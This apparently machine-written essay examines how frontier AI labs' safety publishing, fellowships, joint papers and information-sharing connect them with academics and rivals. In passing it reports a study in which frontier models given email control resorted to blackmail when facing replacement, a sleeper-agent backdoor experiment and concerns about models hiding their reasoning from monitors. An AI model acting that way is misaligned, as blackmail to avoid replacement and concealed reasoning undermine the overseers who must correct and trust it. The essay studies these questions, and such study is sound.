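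By this standard AI research has become more open. At the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied, the share of empirical papers that provided code rose from 13 per cent in 2014 to 69 per cent in 2024. Since 2018 papers with company authors have also tended to describe their experiments more fully than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suspect that companies have stopped submitting the work closest to their products, and that the papers they still submit are much like academic research. But in 2024 the purely academic papers were more likely to provide code at all five conferences.

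Releasing weights can lead to follow-on work faster than publishing any paper. Luong reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Weights also let a university group examine and alter a model it could never have afforded to train, which makes them more useful for some research than the best possible paper.

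But a model's weights don't reveal what data the company used, which methods it tried and abandoned, or why the final one worked. A competitor needs that information to train a better model, so a company can give away its weights and still keep much of its advantage. Weights are also less useful than papers for the barter Hicks described, because they show that a company has know-how but not which of its employees to ask. Many of the 100,000 versions of Qwen are probably adaptations for a particular use, and Alibaba's researchers may learn little from them.

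The argument that weights replace papers also applies only to companies that release the weights of their best models. OpenAI and Google have released smaller open models, gpt-oss and Gemma, while keeping their strongest ones closed. Outsiders have to rely on technical reports for the closed models, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out nearly everything another lab would need to build the same model.

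## Does safety publishing keep AI labs connected to academic researchers?

Frontier AI labs that keep their training methods secret still publish safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. A possible reason, based on Rosenberg's theory, is that a lab that published nothing might lose touch with university scientists. Publishing safety papers regularly may keep those scientists willing to work with the lab, review and criticise its research, and take jobs there. The lab would then maintain these ties by publishing the findings that help its rivals least.

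Rosenberg and Hicks wrote long before these labs existed, so this argument extends their ideas to a case they did not discuss. It holds only if academics take an interest in the labs' safety papers, the labs get something useful back, and they would get less if they stopped publishing. Studies of who writes and cites AI papers offer good evidence about the first condition and some about the second. They cannot settle the third because they do not compare labs that publish safety research with similar labs that don't.

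### What the labs offer academics

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all present safety research on their websites, and they pay outsiders to do more of it. Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Each fellow spends four months on a safety project, with a mentor from the company and about $15,000 a month for computing, and aims to publish the result. Anthropic reports that more than 65 per cent of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and that more than 35 per cent of past fellows later joined the company full-time.

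OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend, mentors and computing support. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI says it still invests heavily in its own alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). If Cohen and Levinthal are right, it needs that investment, because a lab without experienced safety researchers would make poor use of its fellows' findings.

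The labs also give grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million in joint funding with Schmidt Sciences and others for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which three outside groups studied data on how people use the company's models.

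| Scheme | What outsiders get | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fellowship | Mentoring, funding and computing | Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose and shape them |
| OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project | Typically £50,000 to £1 million for each project, from a fund of more than £27 million | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Google DeepMind's joint call | Up to $300,000 or $1 million for each project | Researchers propose projects within four areas set by the funders |
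| Anthropic's usage-data pilot | Aggregate data, which Anthropic collects for them | The outside groups |

Academics can't count on all of this money continuing. AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that the fund is closed to applications and that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

Some of the labs' links to universities have little to do with safety papers. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partners in a programme that gives scientists free use of Claude, and Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) adds 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Papers matter less for bartering, in Hicks's sense, when a company can offer a frontier model instead. A biologist who uses Claude to analyse her data would probably keep using it if Anthropic stopped publishing safety research. But as a customer,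 she has little reason to discuss how Anthropic trains its models. Papers should matter more to the computer scientists who could help with training.

### From a lab's paper to outside work and back

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, is an example of how the exchange can work. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published experiments on small networks that explained how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. As a result, looking at a single neuron reveals little. In 2023 they described a way to separate the concepts into "features" that people can understand.

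Anthropic's fellows later released a free tool that traces how features affect one another as a model produces an answer. For example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tool may suggest that the model identified Texas before answering "Austin". A researcher can then suppress the Texas feature and check whether the answer changes. Anyone can do this with the open models that the tool supports.

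Outsiders have built on this research. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, cite Anthropic's early papers in *Position* to explain why a safety method developed on a small model might also work on a larger one. They describe a test that Narmeen Oozeer and others ran on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The researchers almost eliminated the misbehaviour in a model with half a billion weights by adjusting its internal activity. When they translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, the rate of misbehaviour fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 5 per cent.

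A lab could use such a method if the method also worked on a frontier model. But frontier models are large (GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020), and only the lab can test the method on its own latest model. Outsiders are also unlikely to learn the result, since a lab can adopt an idea without announcing it.

The clearest example of research returning to a lab is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples. The method became a key part of the protections on some of the company's more capable models. However, Anthropic funded and mentored the fellow, so the case resembles a temporary hire more than a university group responding to a paper. The roughly one-third of fellows who stay on also bring what they have learned into the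 company.

### Who cites the labs' safety papers

Strauss and colleagues compared papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those by six leading American universities. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations.

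Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. Across all generative AI research, Anthropic's 62 papers averaged 131 citations and OpenAI's 64 averaged 278, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. This probably understates OpenAI's influence, because the data exclude the roughly 13,000 citations of its 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions.

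So outsiders take a strong interest in what the labs publish. But many of these citations may come from other companies, and a researcher can cite a lab without ever speaking to anyone there. The citation count therefore measures how far the labs' knowledge spreads, but indicates very little about what the labs learn from outsiders.

The labs' choice of subjects fits the access view less well. Safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities', as one would expect if labs used safety research to stay in touch with academics. But the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, where they were already strong, and left most research on ethics and bias to academics. Academics published 53 papers on misinformation and 53 on medical uses, while companies published 8 and 9. Publishing mainly on their strengths makes the labs look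 more like firms trying to steer a field than firms seeking access to it, though they would also need to write about what they know best for academics to take them seriously.

### Do academics and companies write papers together?

Strauss and colleagues note in a footnote that they found surprisingly little co-authorship between the five companies and the six universities. They give no figure, and the comparison leaves out most universities. A paper by Google DeepMind and Oxford, for example, would not count because Oxford wasn't one of the six. Their count of papers fell by about two-fifths when they adjusted for authorship, so people at other institutions had contributed a good deal.

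Maganur and Kejriwal's study of AI preprints covered many more institutions but did not separate out safety research. They measured the shortfall in joint papers between academia and industry by dividing the actual share of such papers by the share that random pairing would produce, so a value of 1 would mean no shortfall. From 2021 to 2025, the monthly value was typically between 0.23 and 0.37, with no lasting rise. They could not determine author affiliations for about a third of the papers. When they estimated these from samples checked by hand, the range rose to between 0.33 and 0.47.

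These values sound very low, partly because of how random mixing works. If every researcher belongs to either a university or a company, the expected share of joint papers is:

1 − a^k − (1 − a)^k

- a is the share of researchers who work at universities.
- k is the number of authors on each paper.

If four-fifths of researchers work at universities and the rest at companies, random mixing would make 32 per cent of two-author papers joint, compared with 67 per cent of five-author papers. The index divides the actual share of joint papers by this expected share. If 20 per cent of papers are actually joint, the index is 0.63 when papers have two authors and 0.30 when they have five. The average paper in the study had 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025, so the share of joint papers had to rise for the index to stay level.

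Companies seem to do most of their published AI research with universities, even though most academics publish without companies. By the adjusted figures for 2025, academics and company researchers wrote 12,380 papers together, while company researchers wrote 3,911 on their own, so about three-quarters of the papers with a company author also had an academic author.

The best evidence that publishing and academic contact go together in AI covers thousands of papers from companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. A paper can also count as joint because one student worked on it during a summer placement. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* reports that joint papers at two leading conferences usually had an academic as first author. This could mean that companies were joining university projects, or that students were writing up work from their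 placements.

Safety papers may also connect a lab with only some of the academics who study AI's harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. It distinguished safety research, on topics such as deceptive models and extreme risks, from ethics research, on topics such as bias and unfair treatment. It found that 83 per cent of ties between co-authors linked people in the same category, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics.

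The division is probably less sharp than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller classified people by the terms in their papers, and 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. They also left out preprints and research posted only on company websites, including much of Anthropic's work, and did not separate company authors from academics. Still, if the labs publish mainly on safety, and safety researchers mostly work with one another, the labs will hear more from academics who share their concerns than from those who think the labs are worrying about the wrong things.

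### Who needs the ticket?

The companies Rosenberg wrote about needed access to science because so much of it was done elsewhere. In frontier AI, by contrast, the most important objects of study are inside the labs. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often find it difficult to do research that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power. A professor of computer science may therefore need OpenAI more than OpenAI needs her. She may even choose projects that will interest the lab, so that her papers help her gain access to it.

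The fellowships give outsiders only some of the resources they lack. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open models and public interfaces, according to the University of Chicago's notice for applicants, *Anthropic Fellows Program*. This access is enough for some important research. In one project, fellows gave 16 frontier models control of email accounts at imaginary companies and found that models from several labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. But the fellows could observe only what the models did, because looking inside a model or retraining it requires its weights.

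Upadhyay and colleagues propose that governments require labs to release a small version of each frontier model within three months of the original, with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights. They estimate that a version with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000 to produce and host. University researchers could then study a model closely related to the one people use, though they would still depend on the lab to tell them whether their results held for the original.

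Because academics depend on the labs, the labs' papers can also influence what academics study. Technion's notice of the multi-agent funding call, *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), lists three papers that inspired the call, the first of which is Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety". Google DeepMind described a problem and then helped pay other people to work on it. Anthropic concedes that academics face a similar problem with the analyses labs publish of how people use AI, which "often answer the lab's questions, rather than their own".

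The labs do not set the academic agenda alone. OpenAI has no say in which projects The Alignment Project supports, and Google DeepMind's partners had their own reasons for choosing multi-agent research. Academics also influenced the labs' agenda before the labs had the money to influence academic research. Strauss and colleagues trace the labs' focus on extreme risks to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and argue that this focus later spread through universities.

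A lab can steer a field while learning from it. If 20 university groups take up a problem that Google DeepMind has described, the lab can use whatever they find, as firms did with the follow-on research that Shvadron studied. But the lab may get answers only to questions it had already thought of. OpenAI gives this as a reason for funding outsiders. It says that labs have no advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that it wants other teams to explore ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. On that reasoning, a lab that shaped academic research too successfully would gain less from its connection to academics.

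### Who decides what outside evaluators can publish?

Labs can also get expert criticism by inviting evaluators inside. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton that set out conditions for such arrangements.

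The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone stationed at one lab from working at another at the same time.

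Both companies disputed parts of this account (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details, and that evaluators are free to say when the cuts are large. Reuters' two sources said both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

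A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, much the same access as employees. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. Anthropic does pay its first embedded evaluator, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

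The dispute casts doubt on the idea that a lab can publish its safety research and keep the rest secret. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks. Anthropic says it cannot share some information, such as details of computing and training. If a lab discovers that a training step makes its models more deceptive, other researchers can't fully check or use that finding unless the lab describes the step. But the same step may also be what makes the model better than its rivals.

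Embedded evaluators may also reduce a lab's need for academic critics. Six people who can read internal documents will probably find faults that no professor could find from outside. But they can't freely discuss what they see, so they do little to bring the lab into the informal exchanges that Hicks, and Dasgupta and David, thought so important to science. Academics will have to rely on the evaluators' published reports. They can test and build on a report that sets out its evidence, but if the lab has removed the evidence, they can only trust the evaluators' conclusions.

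## Does safety publishing keep rival AI labs connected to one another?

The people best able to use a frontier lab's safety findings often work for its competitors. They have models of similar ability, enough computing power to repeat the experiments, and similar problems. A lab might therefore learn more from rivals who read its safety papers than from academics who do, but only if the rivals are willing to help one another, as companies in some older industries have been.

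### Why steel firms helped their competitors

In the 1980s Eric von Hippel of MIT studied 11 American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) reports that staff at ten of the firms routinely traded technical know-how with other steelmakers, sometimes including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone she had met at a conference. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The exception was Quanex, which claimed it had nothing to learn from the others.

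The engineers expected something in return, and they kept back anything vital to their own firm, though they sometimes misjudged what was vital. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton because no other minimill could roll a certain shape, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at an industry meeting.

Von Hippel explained the trading with two quantities:

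- R is what a piece of know-how earns a firm when its trading partner has it too.
- ΔR is the extra amount it earns while the partner doesn't have it.

Suppose two firms each know something the other doesn't. If they trade, each earns R from each piece of knowledge, 2R in total. If they don't, each earns R + ΔR from its own piece, where ΔR is the advantage of being the only firm that has it. Trading therefore pays when R is greater than ΔR, or when what a firm receives is worth more than the advantage it gives up. The table uses invented figures in millions of dollars.

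| What the firms do | Small advantage (R = 10, ΔR = 4) | Large advantage (R = 10, ΔR = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 20 each | 20 each |
| Neither shares | 14 each | 35 each |
| Only one shares | 10 for the firm that shares, 24 for the other | 10 for the firm that shares, 45 for the other |

When know-how gives a firm only a small advantage over its rival, both firms do better by sharing. But each would do better still by taking the other's know-how and giving nothing back, so trading works only if they expect to deal with each other again.

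ΔR can also change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared know-how freely, stopped when a competition for an important government contract was approaching, and resumed once the government awarded it. So close to the deadline, a rival had no time to develop the know-how itself.

Von Hippel relied on mostly telephone interviews with managers and did not measure R or ΔR. His model is consistent with the interviews, but the interviews don't test it. He also found that trading was rare in some industries, such as powdered metals. Bessen and Nuvolari note that most past cases of knowledge sharing were limited in time and place, although they led to major improvements in steam engines and textile machinery.

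The steel engineers also shared know-how in private conversation. A firm that publishes its know-how gives it to every competitor, including those that never give anything back. The model therefore explains private trading better than publishing. A paper can still help start a trade if rivals learn from it whom to call, as Hicks argued about scientists in general.

### Why safety findings may be easier to share

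A better training method can give a lab a large advantage, so ΔR is high. A lab gains much less by keeping a newly discovered jailbreak from competitors, since an obscure weakness in a rival's model would win it few customers.

Labs may also benefit when their rivals' models are safe. Von Hippel gave the example of chemical companies that share information about hazards such as dioxin. Suppose sharing a finding costs a lab $4 million in lost advantage but lowers the chance of an accident at a rival by 5 percentage points. If such an accident would cost the first lab $200 million, through new regulation or lost public trust, sharing saves it $10 million on average. The lab gains a net $6 million even if the rival gives it nothing in return. Because the lab gains more when more rivals use the finding, it has a reason to publish the finding rather than trade it.

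However, some safety research is commercially valuable. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models do what people want, and it helped turn language models into successful chatbots. A lab that found a cheap way to stop its models from cheating on tasks would have a better product to sell. Under von Hippel's condition, labs therefore have more reason to share warnings and reports of weaknesses than the methods that fix them.

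### Papers signed by several labs

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) described this as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon.

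Earlier publishing may have helped bring about the joint paper. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former lab employees, notes that shortly before the paper came out, OpenAI had published a warning about models hiding their reasoning. But the joint paper's first two authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which don't compete with the labs. They may have been better placed than any lab to bring the others together.

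The labs also had a common interest in the subject. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that each company has a reason to develop models whose reasoning people can't read, because it expects a competitor to do so if it doesn't. A joint warning might make each lab a little less worried that the others will go first.

Signing such a paper doesn't require a lab to reveal much. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits published a paper proposing a framework for testing models, according to Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023). That paper probably didn't require the labs to reveal much either. These papers show that safety researchers at rival labs know one another and can agree on a text, but they are weaker evidence that the labs exchange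 know-how.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) found that two Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused less often but made up more.

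The labs gave up little to test each other's models. Each tested models that the other had already released, and OpenAI used the same interface to Claude that customers use. Their main concession was to relax some of the safeguards around their models. OpenAI's gain was also modest. Anthropic's tests included some unusual situations, such as whistleblowing, but the weaknesses they found in OpenAI's models generally matched what OpenAI was already working on.

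It is hard to credit earlier papers with this exchange. OpenAI said it wanted accountability and a chance to find problems it might otherwise miss. Anthropic wanted to improve the field's testing methods and "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Personal ties probably made the exchange easier, since Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI.

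The exercise did not become regular. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had nearly reached a new agreement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the talks reached the contract stage and then collapsed. A rival that tests a model closely may learn how it works or publicise its faults, and either would do more damage around the launch of an important product. That would make labs behave like the aerospace engineers before a contract, but AI companies release new models so often that they may never reach the quiet period afterwards.

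### A private channel for warnings

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Members may use the shared information only to make AI safer and more secure, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

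The Frontier Model Forum provides the clearest case of safety publishing leading to contact between rivals. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the Forum helped brief researchers at other member companies after Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. The publications gave researchers something to discuss, but the researchers still needed the Forum to put them in touch. Experts and lawyers also spent about a year working out what members could share and how to protect them legally, whereas a steel engineer could simply phone a rival.

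A year later, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this has made members' models safer, but it gives no figures and has an interest in reporting success. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the agreement isn't public, and that the announced terms cover dangerous capabilities but don't seem to cover methods of controlling models that have them. The Forum's later mention of safety protocols suggests that members do share some solutions. Still, the agreement is mostly about problems, as we would expect from von Hippel's condition.

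Members also share information to protect their businesses. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese distillation of their models. Von Hippel had suggested that American chipmakers might profit by trading know-how among themselves while keeping it from Japanese ones. A common competitor can lead rivals to cooperate even if none of them publishes research.

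Public alarm may also have brought the labs closer. In mid-September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety measures. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called in an essay for slower development of the most advanced AI. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the talks had been going on for several weeks, so his essay can't have started them. But they followed a series of incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved.

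Competitors that cooperate risk breaking antitrust law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought the three companies needed no special exemption and compared their work to safety cooperation in aviation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's reporting. In July, two US senators had proposed a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that critics suspect the leading labs' safety proposals are partly meant to protect them from smaller rivals. An information exchange open only to large companies could have that effect even if nobody intended it, whereas a published paper is available to everyone.

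### A public reply to a rival's proposal

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for safety thresholds that would apply to all labs (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. He also warned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

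Amodei's essay calling for slower development came out on 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon expressed support for it, according to 凤凰网. Mills reports that on 21 September OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI.

In this case, one lab clearly responded to another's public statement. But Amodei had proposed a policy rather than reported a research finding, so the exchange is poor evidence that safety papers keep rivals in touch. Each company also had a stake in the outcome, since a common standard might restrict one lab more than another. OpenAI may have called for standards partly to influence rules it would have to follow.

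### The safety work that labs don't publish

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and often talks to researchers at AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that these researchers read rival labs' papers and risk reports to learn how others train and monitor their models. She thinks this is the main way competitors learn about one another's work, because sharing details privately is so difficult socially and legally. She says people have tried to set up private exchanges of evidence between labs and found it very hard.

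If Cotra is right, papers matter more in AI than they did in steel. Steel engineers could seldom find what they needed in print, so they called someone. AI researchers find it harder to call and have to rely on what is published. Unfortunately, she also reports that the published documents are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

Labs also leave much of their safety work unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work wasn't published. Responding to a similar complaint, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said the company did publish most of its research on extreme risks. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a much broader range of work, including efforts to stop hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered meeting resistance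 when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to extreme risks. An Anthropic researcher described a policy of publishing safety research, though not all of it, even when doing so hurt the company commercially.

The essay gives several reasons for withholding safety research:

- **Competition.** Business customers want reliable models, and a lab that is ahead on safety would also find it easier to comply with stricter laws.
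- **Overlap with capabilities.** A study of how a model works may also show how to make it more efficient.
- **Misuse.** A description of a successful jailbreak can help anyone who wants to attack a model that is already in use.
- **Lack of time.** Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and many useful improvements seem too small to write up.
- **Reputation.** A lab that reports a problem it can't solve may look worse than one that never mentions it.

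The essay's anonymous sources can't show how often each reason applies. The essay suggests that lack of time and the small size of many improvements explain most unpublished work. These reasons are less troubling than hoarding, but they are still a problem for the access view, because labs that relied on safety papers to learn from rivals should be willing to spend more time writing them.

Self-driving cars may show where AI is heading. A 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in the industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. One interviewee complained that companies kept driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data. A self-driving car company must show that its cars are safe before it can put them on the road, so safety knowledge has a high ΔR. If governments start to require similar proof before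 AI models can be released, labs will have more reason to do safety research and less reason to share it.

### Should labs have to share everything?

Cotra has argued that the public should be able to see far more of the labs' research. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (July 2026), she praises a plan by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Under the plan, almost anything an AI company's researchers can see, such as training code and experimental results, would be public. Outsiders could also pay to run experiments on the latest models. The companies would still keep model weights and customer data secure.

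She bases her argument partly on METR's experience of preparing a report on the risks at four companies. METR had to link each question to a particular risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe how it trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. If everything were open, outsiders could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at competing labs would be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and would be glad to catch a rival breaking the rules.

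The plan would reduce von Hippel's ΔR, the extra profit from having a method that rivals lack, to almost nothing, because no lab could keep a method to itself. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since labs would have less reason to race for better training methods. But labs would also have less commercial reason to pay for safety research, which is the problem Arrow described for research in general. Governments might then have to pay for it or require companies to do it.

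Cotra concedes that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US government to oppose it, and admits that openness would help secret AI projects. It guesses that roughly 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47 per cent if companies released only edited reports, and 14 per cent if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. If those guesses are right, edited reports would protect much less than companies might hope, but the group acknowledges that it has no expertise in security.

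Total openness could make safety research worse. A lab that can't hide an embarrassing result may avoid the experiments that would produce one and run tests it expects to pass, which the AI Futures Project calls "safety theater". Openness also doesn't settle what to do about a danger once everyone can see it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports wide public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that the plan gives the two governments no procedure for making decisions.

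Cotra expects the world to settle for a more limited arrangement, in which outside evaluators inspect the labs. In September she proposed that these evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that each lab can learn what the others do in enough detail to try it. METR had come fairly close to this in August, when it published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR explained its methods but left out its prompts and code, so a rival lab would have to write its own to repeat the analysis.
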